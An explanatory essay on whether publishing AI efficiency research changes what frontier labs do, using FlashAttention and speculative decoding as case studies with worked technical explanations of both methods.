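# The counterfactual impact of publishing AI efficiency research that leading labs may already know

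## What it means for a paper to change what a leading lab does

Efficiency research in artificial intelligence is the search for methods, called efficiency techniques, that reach the same model performance with less computation, memory, data or time. University groups, start-ups and amateurs publish many of these techniques, and anyone can read about them, including the frontier labs. These are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models on the largest computing budgets. Some researchers hesitate to publish because they do not want to speed those companies up. The usual reply is that these researchers overrate their own influence, since a company with thousands of employees and enormous numbers of chips has surely found the technique already.

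The question matters most to people who want AI models to stay small. Suppose a group finds an efficient way to train small models that are simple enough that a person might understand how they work by inspecting them. The group has good reason to publish because it wants others to build such models, but the method may work just as well on very large ones.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, came out of a similar worry. It proposed building systems whose limits people could predict. One commenter took this to mean many fairly small components working together instead of one giant network, and *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* suggests specialised models for particular tasks as one way to achieve this. Conjecture kept most of the technical details to itself, explaining in *Cognitive Emulation* that "most other actors are racing for as powerful and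 general AIs as possible". Several commenters complained that they could not evaluate a plan with so little detail, and one called it a wish.

A method for small models can also help large developers because cheaper training has two effects, which Heim and Pilz distinguish in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, thanks to better hardware and methods. Under the performance effect, a developer with a fixed budget gets more performance than before. A group that wants cheap small models is seeking the access effect, but the same method also produces the performance effect, whoever gains more.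 Heim and Pilz assume, for simplicity, that every developer has equal access to efficiency improvements, and the argument over publishing is largely about whether that assumption holds.

### Training, inference and attention

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The optimizer is the rule that determines how far and in which direction each parameter moves.

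Inference is the use of the finished model. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token ordinarily takes another pass through the whole model. A developer pays a very large sum once for a training run, then a small sum for inference every time somebody asks a question. A technique can reduce one of these costs without reducing the other.

Today's leading language models are mostly transformers, a design that eight Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token in the text, revises the lists and passes them to the next layer. One part of the layer revises each token's list separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion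 to their relevance. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", attention can connect "was" to "dog". Because attention scores every token against every earlier one, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of scores the model must compute.

Researchers can try to save compute with a better optimizer, a more efficient attention mechanism, a more efficient arrangement of layers, or a way to generate more than one token per forward pass.

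### Four states of knowledge

When somebody says that a lab "already knows" a technique, the phrase could describe quite different situations.

A paper has the most potential to change what a leading lab does when nobody at the lab has thought of its idea.

A lab may also know an idea but lack the working code, settings and fixes needed to use it. Perhaps a researcher described it in an internal memo, or tried it for a week and moved on when the training run went wrong. Many machine learning ideas are easy to state but fail in practice until someone finds the right settings or writes fast enough code. A paper published with good code gives the lab these missing pieces.

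The lab may also have tested the technique and rejected it. It may have been right to do so, or its test may have been faulty or run at the wrong scale. Some techniques are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows or shrinks as models and computing budgets grow. A paper that fixes the fault, or reports results at a scale the lab never tried, gives the lab's staff a reason to reconsider.

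Finally, the lab may already be using the technique in its own models, which is called prior use. The paper then changes very little, apart from some details and letting competitors read about the technique too.

A lab has prior knowledge of a technique if it had the idea before it was public. That is true in every one of these situations except the one where the lab lacks the idea. So labs can "already know" a technique that none of them uses, and publishing it could still lead them to put it into their models. Anyone who cites prior knowledge as a reason not to worry also needs to argue that the labs are using the technique or had good grounds for dropping it.

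Leading labs may also differ in what they already know. If a former OpenAI engineer remembers a technique from two years ago, that is evidence only about OpenAI. The secrecy that kept the technique from the public also kept it, at least partly, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although people who change employers take what they know with them. If only one of three labs uses a technique, a paper describing it may do nothing for that lab but help the other two, which narrows the first lab's lead and raises the overall level of efficiency. Even within one company, a researcher may know a technique that the team training the main model has never heard of.

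### Counterfactual impact as a product

The counterfactual impact of a paper is the difference between what happened after its publication and what would have happened without it. For one technique and one lab, its expected size is a product of four factors:

*chance that the lab does not yet use the technique × chance that it adopts the technique because of the paper × months by which adoption comes earlier × gain*

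The first factor concerns whether a lab uses the idea, for the reasons above. A lab that knows the idea but has set it aside counts as not using it.

The second question is what happens once the paper is out. Labs ignore most papers. The technique may not suit their chips, it may clash with something they already do, or the team may distrust a result from a model a thousand times smaller than its own. The condition "because of the paper" also excludes labs that were about to start using the technique anyway.

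The third factor, the number of months gained, depends on when the technique would otherwise have first reached the lab, whether through the lab's own research, a new hire, or someone else's paper. Parallel discovery, in which two or more groups find the same thing independently, therefore reduces the months gained even when no lab has the idea yet. If a second university group would have posted the same method five weeks later, the first group brought it forward by five weeks at most.

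The gain is the size of the improvement at the lab's own scale, which may differ considerably from the figure in the paper's abstract. A common measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to give the same improvement without the technique. A gain of 2 means the lab would otherwise have needed twice the compute, and a gain of 1 means the technique doesn't help. The product should therefore use the logarithm of the gain, which is zero when the technique doesn't help. The logarithms also add when a lab combines techniques, provided the techniques don't interfere with each other.

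Because the factors multiply, the impact is small if any one of them is near zero. The objection that labs already know the technique addresses only the first factor, and it holds only if labs that know the technique also use it. A stronger argument that publication is harmless may be that the technique would have come out within weeks anyway, which concerns the third factor. The impact on the whole field is the sum of the products for each lab.

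The factors are also correlated, so guesses that ignore this are misleading. Many people look for large savings in the obvious places, so a technique that promises one there is more likely to be in use somewhere already and to be discovered independently soon. The papers most able to change what a lab does would be those that report a large gain where few people were looking.

A lab can also learn from a paper that an idea it already had works. Labs have more ideas than computing time to test them, so a credible success elsewhere is a reason to test an idea sooner. This effect belongs to the second factor in the product and applies both to labs without the recipe and to labs that tried the technique and gave up. Even a group that announces a striking result but withholds the method gives every lab with the same idea a reason to return to it. The strength of that reason depends on who reports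 the result and how large a model they tested it on.

### The two positions

The case that publication changes little starts with how many people already work on making models more capable. In the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, which concerns research into how neural networks work internally, one participant pointed out that very few people do such research, while a great many work on capabilities. The participant added that getting more performance out of training is hard and people are trying many things, so research with a different aim is unlikely to stumble on an improvement. That last point doesn't apply to efficiency research, which aims directly at such improvements, but the point about numbers applies more strongly. So many well-paid people with far more computing power are looking for the same improvements that an outside group should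 expect someone to have already found what it finds.

The same participant doubted that even Gwern, a widely read independent writer on AI, accounts for more than 1% of the variation in AI capabilities, and thought the figure was probably below 0.1%. If that is the upper limit for an influential individual, an ordinary paper must have far less effect. Not publishing also has downsides, which are easier to see. Another commenter quoted an argument that tools improve through thousands of small corrections by their users, and that a world where capabilities arrive six months sooner but everybody can look inside their models is better than one without the tools. A group with a method for making cheap, inspectable models could make a similar argument for publishing it.

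The opposing case has one very large example, in which one company's public paper supplied the foundation for a rival's main product. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts how ChatGPT, a product of that line, took Google by surprise, and how Google responded by declaring a "code red" and reorganising.

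Google appears to believe that rivals could learn from its papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), those scientists said the stricter vetting was meant to protect its competitive edge. Generative AI papers that the company considers "strategic" now wait six months, Márquez writes, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management blocks some papers entirely. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," one researcher told the Financial Times. People inside a frontier lab can guess better than outsiders what other labs know, and if they believed their rivals already knew everything worth knowing, a six-month delay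 would only inconvenience their own staff.

Defenders of caution also object to counting only one individual's effect. Someone replying in the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* granted that almost no single person accounts for even 0.1% of the speed of progress, but put the effect of shared publishing norms at something like 10%. Both commenters' figures were guesses made without data. The disagreement is still real, because a researcher who asks whether their own paper will matter and one who asks what would happen if everyone like them published can agree on every fact and decide differently. The effects of publishing are also hard to foresee. One commenter in the interpretability debate thought that people often learn what an insight is good for only years after its publication. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives Hungry Hungry Hippos,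 a language-model design, as an example of interpretability research contributing to capabilities work, though it allows that the design may not be a milestone in itself.

The transformer example proves that a paper can redirect a leading developer. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens now, because OpenAI was much smaller in 2017. DeepMind's embargo is also limited evidence, because a DeepMind paper comes with tests on frontier hardware and a frontier lab's reputation. It therefore confirms an idea far more convincingly than a paper from a university group with a few dozen chips. DeepMind also had concerns other than rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats the same newspaper report's claim that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly.

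### Why outsiders can rarely check

Rules like DeepMind's prevent outsiders from checking directly whether a paper changed what a lab does. Labs can read all the research universities publish, but they choose which of their own results to release. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, according to the same article, the top firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret, and in some cases to stop publishing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also describes a study that found AI companies withholding key information.

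In a July 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis measured how much 317 AI companies valued above $1 billion publish. They counted papers with an employee as first or last author, the places that usually go to the main contributors. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies (52.4%) had none. Together, the companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers that appeared worldwide in 2025, about one in a thousand. OpenAI received 39.4% of all citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers. A company's valuation had practically no correlation with its number of papers (0.017).

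These figures describe start-ups in general better than they describe frontier labs. Most of the 317 companies do not train leading models, and the sample of private firms leaves out Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company. Counting papers also misses much of what companies release. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026) notes that many now announce models in blog posts and technical reports and put out code or data outside academic channels, and that Chinese companies publish more regularly than American ones. It also gives a commercial reason not to publish. A drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, but the whole AI industry used the transformer for free even though Google had patented parts of it.

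Loisel and colleagues could not count research that circulates only inside companies, which is the research needed to judge whether a lab already knew a technique. Outsiders have only partial evidence, such as a former employee's recollection or an open-weight model, whose architecture anyone can inspect because its trained parameters are available to download. Sometimes a lab announces, after somebody else has published a technique, that it already had it. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check the lab's records, so the lab risks little by making it.

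## FlashAttention, a university method that became standard software

FlashAttention is a program that computes attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, faster and with much less memory than earlier programs. A group based mostly at Stanford released it in 2022. By then, staff at two large companies had published most of the ideas behind it, and Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) called its two main techniques "well-established" in *FlashAttention*. The case shows that knowing an idea can be very different from having a program that uses it.

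### How it avoids storing the scores

Many developers train language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU has a large main memory and small amounts of much faster memory next to its processors. On the A100, the NVIDIA chip that Dao and colleagues mainly used, the main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Each of the chip's 108 processors has 192 kilobytes of fast memory, and together these fast memories transfer about 19 terabytes a second. If a result is too big for the fast memory, the processors have to send it to main memory and fetch it again for the next step. These transfers often take longer than the arithmetic.

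Attention produces a very large result of this kind. The model gives each token three lists of *d* numbers, a query, a key and a value, where *d* is usually between 64 and 128. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. An ordinary program then takes three steps:

1. It reads the queries and keys, computes a score for every pair of tokens, and writes the table of scores to main memory. For *n* tokens the table has *n* rows and *n* columns.
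2. It reads the scores back, converts each row into weights that add up to 1, and writes an equally large table of weights to main memory.
3. It reads the weights and the values, and writes out a weighted average of the values for each token.

For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table of scores has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million. At two bytes per entry, it takes up about 134 megabytes. A layer runs several copies of this calculation in parallel, called "heads". With 16 heads, the scores take up about 2.1 gigabytes, and the weights take up another 2.1 gigabytes. The queries used to compute the scores take up only about one megabyte per head.

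FlashAttention cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory. It computes the scores for one block of queries against one block of keys, uses them immediately and discards them, so it never writes either table to main memory.

The second step makes this difficult because softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, seems to need the whole row at once. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of these exponentials over the row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score first, which may be in the last block, because the exponentials could otherwise become too large for the computer to represent.

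The solution is to keep running totals. For each row the program remembers the largest score so far, *m*, and the sum of exponentials so far, *ℓ*. When a new block arrives, it updates them:

*new m = max(old m, block m)*

*new ℓ = old ℓ × e^(old m − new m) + block ℓ × e^(block m − new m)*

Suppose a row has the scores 1 and 3 in its first block and 5 and 2 in its second. After the first block, *m* is 3 and *ℓ* is e^(−2) + 1, or 1.14. The second block has a larger maximum, 5, so the program multiplies the old total by e^(−2), which gives 0.15, and adds the second block's own sum, 1 + e^(−3), or 1.05. The new total is 1.20, the same as if the program had processed all four scores together. The program corrects its running weighted average in the same way, so the final output is exact apart from rounding.

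Training also needs a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This pass reuses the attention weights, so an ordinary program stores them. FlashAttention stores only the output and the running totals, and recalculates the weights block by block. On a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with texts of 1,024 tokens, this meant 13% more arithmetic. But traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time spent on attention fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

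Dao and colleagues proved that ordinary attention moves an amount of data proportional to *nd + n²*, while FlashAttention moves an amount proportional to *n²d²/M*, where *M* is the size of the fast memory. Both amounts grow with the square of the text's length, but FlashAttention moves less data because *d²* is many times smaller than *M*. They also proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's rate of growth for every size of fast memory.

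FlashAttention's output is exact, so a lab could adopt it without worrying that its model would get worse. Earlier researchers had tried to save time by approximating attention, but a lab that used an approximation had to check how it affected quality at the lab's own scale. Many of the approximations did not run faster in practice, because they reduced arithmetic without addressing memory traffic.

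### How much it saves

The gain depended heavily on what code a developer was already using. On eight A100s, training a small GPT-2 took 9.5 days with the widely used code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software. It took 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention, which was therefore 3.5 times as fast as the Hugging Face code. The gain was smaller over the best public code, an NVIDIA program that held the record for training BERT, a Google language model, in the public speed benchmark MLPerf 1.1. FlashAttention took 17.4 minutes compared with 20.0 for NVIDIA's program, a speedup of about 15%.

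FlashAttention used up to 20 times less memory, which made longer texts practical. A small GPT-2 trained with FlashAttention on texts of 4,096 tokens finished in 3.6 days, faster than with Megatron-LM on texts a quarter as long, and it predicted text better. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention generally computes attention two to three times faster than standard code in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models.

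*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), which introduced a faster version, gives figures for larger models. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first FlashAttention raised the speed of the whole training run from 142 to 189 trillion operations per second per chip on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and from 72 to 170 on texts of about 8,000 tokens. This is like having 1.3 times as many chips for the shorter texts and 2.4 times as many for the longer ones.

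These models were still far smaller than a frontier lab's, and the gain depends on scale. Dao counts the arithmetic for training on one text as *6nP + 12Lhn²*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the text, *P* the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers and *h* the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The second term is the part that attention adds. A standard transformer has roughly *12Lh²* parameters, so the second term divided by the first is roughly *n/6h*. For a text of 2,048 tokens, this is 17% when *h* is 2,048 but less than 3% when *h* is 12,288. Attention takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic because of the memory traffic, but that share also falls as *h* grows. A lab that trained a very large model on short texts would have gained much less than the published tables suggest, and more as its texts grew longer.

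### What NVIDIA and Google had already published

The running totals came from NVIDIA. In *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) adapted a 1962 method for calculating a variance in one pass. Their version needed three memory accesses per score instead of four, and ran up to 1.3 times faster. They had in mind the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word, and did not discuss attention. But they pointed out that merging softmax with the layer before it would save another memory access, though they called this change "more challenging". FlashAttention merges softmax in a similar way inside attention, combining it with the multiplication of queries and keys that precedes it.

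Google researchers came closer in December 2021, about six months before FlashAttention. In *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, Rabe and Staats (2021) showed how to compute exact attention in blocks without storing the full table. At 16,384 tokens, their program reduced the extra memory by a factor of 59 when running a model and 32 when calculating the adjustments for training, but it ran 13% and 35% slower than ordinary attention, respectively. They called their method a simple trick which "appears to have been simply overlooked by the community". After releasing a first draft, they learned that Jang and colleagues had published the method's central equation in 2019 for a different purpose, so at least two groups had found this part of the idea separately.

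The third ingredient was working code, an attention program called FMHA by Young-Jun Ko in NVIDIA's public Apex library. It merged the steps of attention into one kernel, a single GPU operation. Dao and colleagues write that it was the fastest implementation they knew of when they started, and that almost all MLPerf 1.1 entries for BERT on NVIDIA chips used it. It handled texts of up to 512 tokens, ran only on the A100, and still wrote the table of weights to main memory for the backward pass. Dao and colleagues started from this code, and Ko explained it to them.

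On short texts, FlashAttention was hardly faster than Ko's program. It was 4% slower at 128 tokens, 8% faster at 256 and 5% faster at 512. A 5% saving on attention cannot by itself make a whole training run 15% faster, so part of the BERT result probably came from other differences between the two programs. FlashAttention's advantages were that it still worked at 64,000 tokens and ran on two generations of NVIDIA chips.

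Rabe and Staats at Google had tried to reduce peak memory use. Dao and colleagues at Stanford tried to reduce memory traffic, because it determined the running time, and lower memory use followed. They also changed the method in two ways. Their program updates a single output as it goes, whereas the Google program stores a partial output for each block and combines them at the end. They also worked out the backward pass by hand, so that their program recomputes the attention weights but not each block's partial output.

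The rest of the work was engineering, which the group did in CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language, because common tools such as PyTorch did not give programmers enough control over memory. The group listed the "significant engineering effort" of writing a CUDA kernel as a limitation, and warned that a kernel written for one kind of chip may not transfer to another. Neither company had published this recipe, the working code and fixes that turn a known idea into a usable method.

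### How companies took it up

Thirteen months after the first release, Dao wrote that FlashAttention "has seen wide adoption in large-scale training and inference of Transformers". An inventor's claim that his own method is widely used is weak evidence, but Dao also named people who had implemented it. Driss Guessous had built it into PyTorch, so developers could use it without reading the paper. Daniel Haziza had written a version for xformers, a library from Facebook's research division. Phil Tillet had written one in Triton, a GPU programming language whose code is in OpenAI's public repository.

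Tillet's version also led to improvements in the original. Dao credits him with first suggesting and implementing two changes that went into FlashAttention-2: swapping the order of the program's two loops, and dividing one long text among many processors. So by mid-2023, a frontier lab's repository contained code that built on the university method, and Dao had adopted improvements from that code. Dao, by then at Princeton as well as Stanford, wrote the FlashAttention-2 paper alone.

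Company employees became co-authors with the third version, *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, July 2024), whose team included staff from Meta, NVIDIA, Colfax Research and Together AI. They wrote it because FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the theoretical maximum speed on NVIDIA's new H100 chip. The H100 can fetch data, multiply matrices and calculate exponentials at the same time, but FlashAttention-2 did these largely in turn. FlashAttention-3 lets one group of threads calculate its softmax while another multiplies matrices.

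FlashAttention needed another redesign for the next chip, the B200, which multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but is no faster at calculating exponentials. In each clock cycle, each of its processors can do 8,192 matrix multiplication operations but only 16 exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates some exponentials with polynomials, using parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle. It also skips corrections to the running totals when they are unnecessary.

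| Version | Source | Authors' institutions | Chip | Reported speed-up | Share of chip's maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | Dao and colleagues | Mostly Stanford | A100 | 2–4× over standard attention | 25–40% |
| 2 (July 2023) | Dao | Princeton, Stanford | A100 | About 2× over version 1 | 50–73% |
| 3 (July 2024) | Shah and colleagues | Colfax, Meta, NVIDIA, Georgia Tech, Princeton, Together AI | H100 | 1.5–2× over version 2 | Up to 75% |
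| 4 (March 2026) | Zadouri and colleagues | Princeton, Meta, Colfax, NVIDIA, Georgia Tech, Together AI | B200 | Up to 1.3× over NVIDIA's cuDNN library | Up to 71% |

NVIDIA now promotes FlashAttention-4 on its developer website as a reason to use its newest chips. Meta staff are still publishing improvements to the design. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), a draft from September, reports an average gain of 7.3% over version 4. Improving on version 4 takes deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated debugging and profiling, according to *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search by AI agents.

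These documents show that the companies that make chips and programming tools adopted FlashAttention, but not what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind use to train their main models.

### How far the release brought the method forward

It is hard to tell whether any lab was already using such a program. Neither Dao and colleagues nor Rabe and Staats mention a comparable private kernel at Google or OpenAI before mid-2022, but this is only weak evidence that none existed. Dao's group at Stanford could compare its work only with code it knew about. Rabe and Staats, who worked at Google, may not have known about every other team's code there or been free to describe it.

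Context lengths, the amounts of text that models can take in at once, are indirect evidence of what labs were using. In July 2023 Dao listed some models from the previous year that accepted much longer texts than before, including GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude with 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, the table of scores for one head takes up 20 gigabytes, half the main memory of the smaller A100, so Anthropic must have had some way to avoid holding whole tables by then. It could have been FlashAttention, a kernel of Anthropic's own, or the older and often slower practice of processing the queries a few at a time. These models came out after FlashAttention was released, so their context lengths cannot show that any lab had the method first.

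The evidence about timing points both ways. The Google paper came out six months before FlashAttention, Ko's kernel was public, and longer texts were becoming more valuable. Somebody at NVIDIA might well have combined the paper's method with Ko's kernel within a year, in which case the university release saved the labs months at most. On the other hand, NVIDIA's researchers had pointed towards a merged softmax in 2018, and four years later the company's fastest public kernel for attention still stored the table of weights and stopped at 512 tokens. That is a long delay for the company with the best engineers, chips and commercial reason to make attention fast, although models such as BERT worked with short texts and gave it little reason to hurry.

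Some labs also stood to gain more than others. Google trains its models on its own TPU chips. In a later revision of their paper, Rabe and Staats credited the Stanford group with showing that the memory savings could bring large speed-ups on GPUs. They explained that ordinary attention already made balanced use of a TPU's arithmetic and memory speed, which was one reason their own program had not run faster. The release was therefore probably worth less to Google than to a lab that trained on NVIDIA GPUs, regardless of what either already knew.

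Publishing the later versions had less room to speed up progress, because NVIDIA's own cuDNN library already had a fast attention kernel for the H100 by the time version 3 appeared. Shah and colleagues' version 3 was faster than cuDNN on long texts at ordinary precision. With less precise 8-bit numbers, it was faster when *d*, the length of each query, was 64. When *d* was 128 or 256, it only matched cuDNN, and it was slower if each token could draw only on earlier tokens, as in models that write text. Meta and NVIDIA employees helped write versions 3 and 4, so those companies could hardly have learned of them from the papers. Publication could still help OpenAI, Anthropic and everyone else who used the code.

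In early 2022, someone reviewing whether a technique should be published might have asked whether large companies already knew how to compute exact attention in blocks. They did, since Google researchers had published a way to do it. But Google's program ran slower than ordinary attention, and NVIDIA's fast one handled at most 512 tokens, so the reviewer would also have had to ask whether anyone had a version that was fast on long texts.

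## Speculative decoding, found independently by several teams

Speculative decoding makes a language model generate text faster. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions at once. Google Research and DeepMind separately developed the same version of the method and published it within about three months of each other. A team from Peking University and Microsoft had already published a similar method in 2022. This supports the argument that withholding a paper achieves little because somebody else is about to publish the same thing.

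### How the large model checks a draft

Memory traffic limits the speed of both attention and inference. The chips must read all of the model's parameters from memory for each token they produce. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) explains that modern chips can usually do hundreds of operations for each byte they read, while a transformer producing text needs only a few. This leaves most of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle, so a large model can score five tokens in about the time it takes to produce one.

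Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity in rounds of three steps:

1. A small "draft model" writes *k* tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes the text and all *k* draft tokens in a single pass, and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and accepts or rejects each token. At the first rejection it picks a replacement and throws away the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token using the large model's probabilities.

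Each round therefore produces at least one token and at most *k* + 1.

Language models usually choose their next token at random, according to the probabilities they have calculated. The accept-or-reject rule has to leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. Let *q(x)* be the probability that the draft model gave to token *x*, and *p(x)* the probability that the large model gives it. If *p(x)* is at least as high as *q(x)*, the program accepts the token. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability *p(x)/q(x)*. After a rejection, it draws the replacement only from tokens for which *p* is higher than *q*, with probability proportional to *p − q*.

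Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and the large model gives "good" a 60% chance and "long" a 40% chance. The draft model gives them 80% and 20%. It proposes "good" 80% of the time, and the program accepts three quarters of those proposals, so "good" comes out 60% of the time. The program replaces the rejected quarter, which is 20% of all cases, with "long". It also accepts "long" whenever the draft model proposes it, which is another 20% of cases. "Long" therefore comes out 40% of the time, just as it would have without the draft model.

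Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, prove that this works for any two models. The chance that the draft model proposes *x* and the program accepts it is *q(x)* × min(1, *p(x)/q(x)*), which equals min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*). This falls short of *p(x)* by *p(x)* − min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*). The shortfalls for all tokens add up to the overall chance of a rejection, and the replacement rule chooses each token in proportion to its shortfall, which brings the total chance of producing *x* to *p(x)*. A bad draft model therefore makes the method slower but cannot change the distribution of the text.

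The speed depends on the acceptance rate *a*, the average chance that the program accepts a draft token. If every token has the same independent chance, the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

*1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)*

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. Each extra draft token adds less than the one before, because it counts only if the program has accepted all the earlier ones. At the same acceptance rate, even an endless draft would average only five tokens per pass.

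The draft model takes time too. If each of its passes takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, drafting four tokens makes the round 20% longer, which cuts the speed-up from 3.4 to 2.8. The large model also does almost 50% more arithmetic per token in this example, because it processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens.

That extra work adds no delay only while the chips have spare capacity. A company with many users can also process their requests in batches, reading the parameters once for each batch, which uses up the same spare capacity. The Google, DeepMind and Peking–Microsoft teams measured their main reported speed-ups on one request at a time, so a frontier lab with busy servers would probably gain less.

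### Four papers and their claims to priority

*Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) had already described drafting several tokens and checking them together. Stern was an intern at Google Brain, and the other two had co-written the transformer paper. They added output layers to the large model so that it guessed several tokens ahead as well as the next one, without a separate draft model. Their method gave the same output as the original model only under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. It about doubled the speed without losing quality. Looser checking and some retraining made it up to four times as fast, with a small loss of quality.

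They released their code, but few people followed it up. In *Speculative Decoding*, Xia, Ge and colleagues (2022) say they think the modest speed-ups led researchers to underestimate the approach and leave it "dormant for years". Some of them had worked on a special case in 2021, a program for correcting grammar that used the uncorrected sentence as its draft. In March 2022 they posted a general version with a separate model designed and trained for drafting. It translated text about five times as fast as the standard method they compared it with. Part of that gain came from a looser check, which accepted a draft token if it was among the large model's three most likely tokens and not much less likely than the first. The translations were as good as the original model's but not identical, scoring 86.5 for similarity on a scale where 100 means identical text.

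Leviathan and colleagues at Google Research then published the exact rule in November 2022. They tested it on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, using existing smaller models to write the drafts. With a draft model of 77 million parameters, translation ran 3.4 times as fast under greedy decoding and 2.6 times as fast with random sampling. Under greedy decoding, a draft model ten times larger raised the acceptance rate from 0.75 to 0.82 but was so much slower that translation ran only 1.7 times as fast.

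In February 2023 DeepMind published the same rule in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023). The team applied it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model spread over 16 chips, which then wrote summaries 1.92 times as fast and computer code 2.46 times as fast. Their main addition was a wide draft model with only eight layers, which needed 1.8 milliseconds per token on the same 16 chips, compared with 14.1 for Chinchilla. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model would have been a poor draft model because it needed at least 5 milliseconds per token, and adding chips made it slower because they then spent more time communicating.

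| First public | Team | Institutions | Source of the draft | Same output as the large model? | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Stern and colleagues | Google Brain, Berkeley | Extra output layers | Only with greedy decoding | About 2×, or up to 4× with some loss of quality |
| March 2022 | Xia and colleagues | Peking University, Microsoft Research Asia | Specially trained model | Nearly | About 5× |
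| November 2022 | Leviathan and colleagues | Google Research | Existing smaller model | Yes | 2.3–3.4× |
| February 2023 | Chen and colleagues | DeepMind | Specially trained model | Yes | 1.9–2.5× |

The teams disagree about who followed whom. Chen and colleagues write that they worked "concurrently and independently" of the Google Research team and that the core idea is the same. In a later revision of their own paper, Leviathan and colleagues also call DeepMind's work independent. Xia and colleagues count both papers among the "following studies" that took up their method. Leviathan and colleagues discuss the 2018 paper and the grammar program but do not cite Xia and colleagues' March paper, which they may not have seen. Both teams ended up using the name "speculative decoding", but this is weak evidence that one followed the other, since "speculative execution" is a standard term for a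 similar technique in computer processors. Chen and colleagues cite a May 2022 report by the Peking–Microsoft group, so DeepMind knew of that line of work by the time it published.

Two teams found the exact rule separately, but they started from an idea that had been public since 2018. Both teams worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it is a little surprising that they duplicated each other's work.

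### Research on parallel discovery

Historians and sociologists have long collected cases like this one. In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton assembled 264 of them, which he called "multiple discoveries". Well-known examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the theory of natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Merton thought that such cases were the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look solitary only because the other people working on them stopped when they saw the first publication. But a list of multiple discoveries doesn't show what share of all discoveries they make up, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

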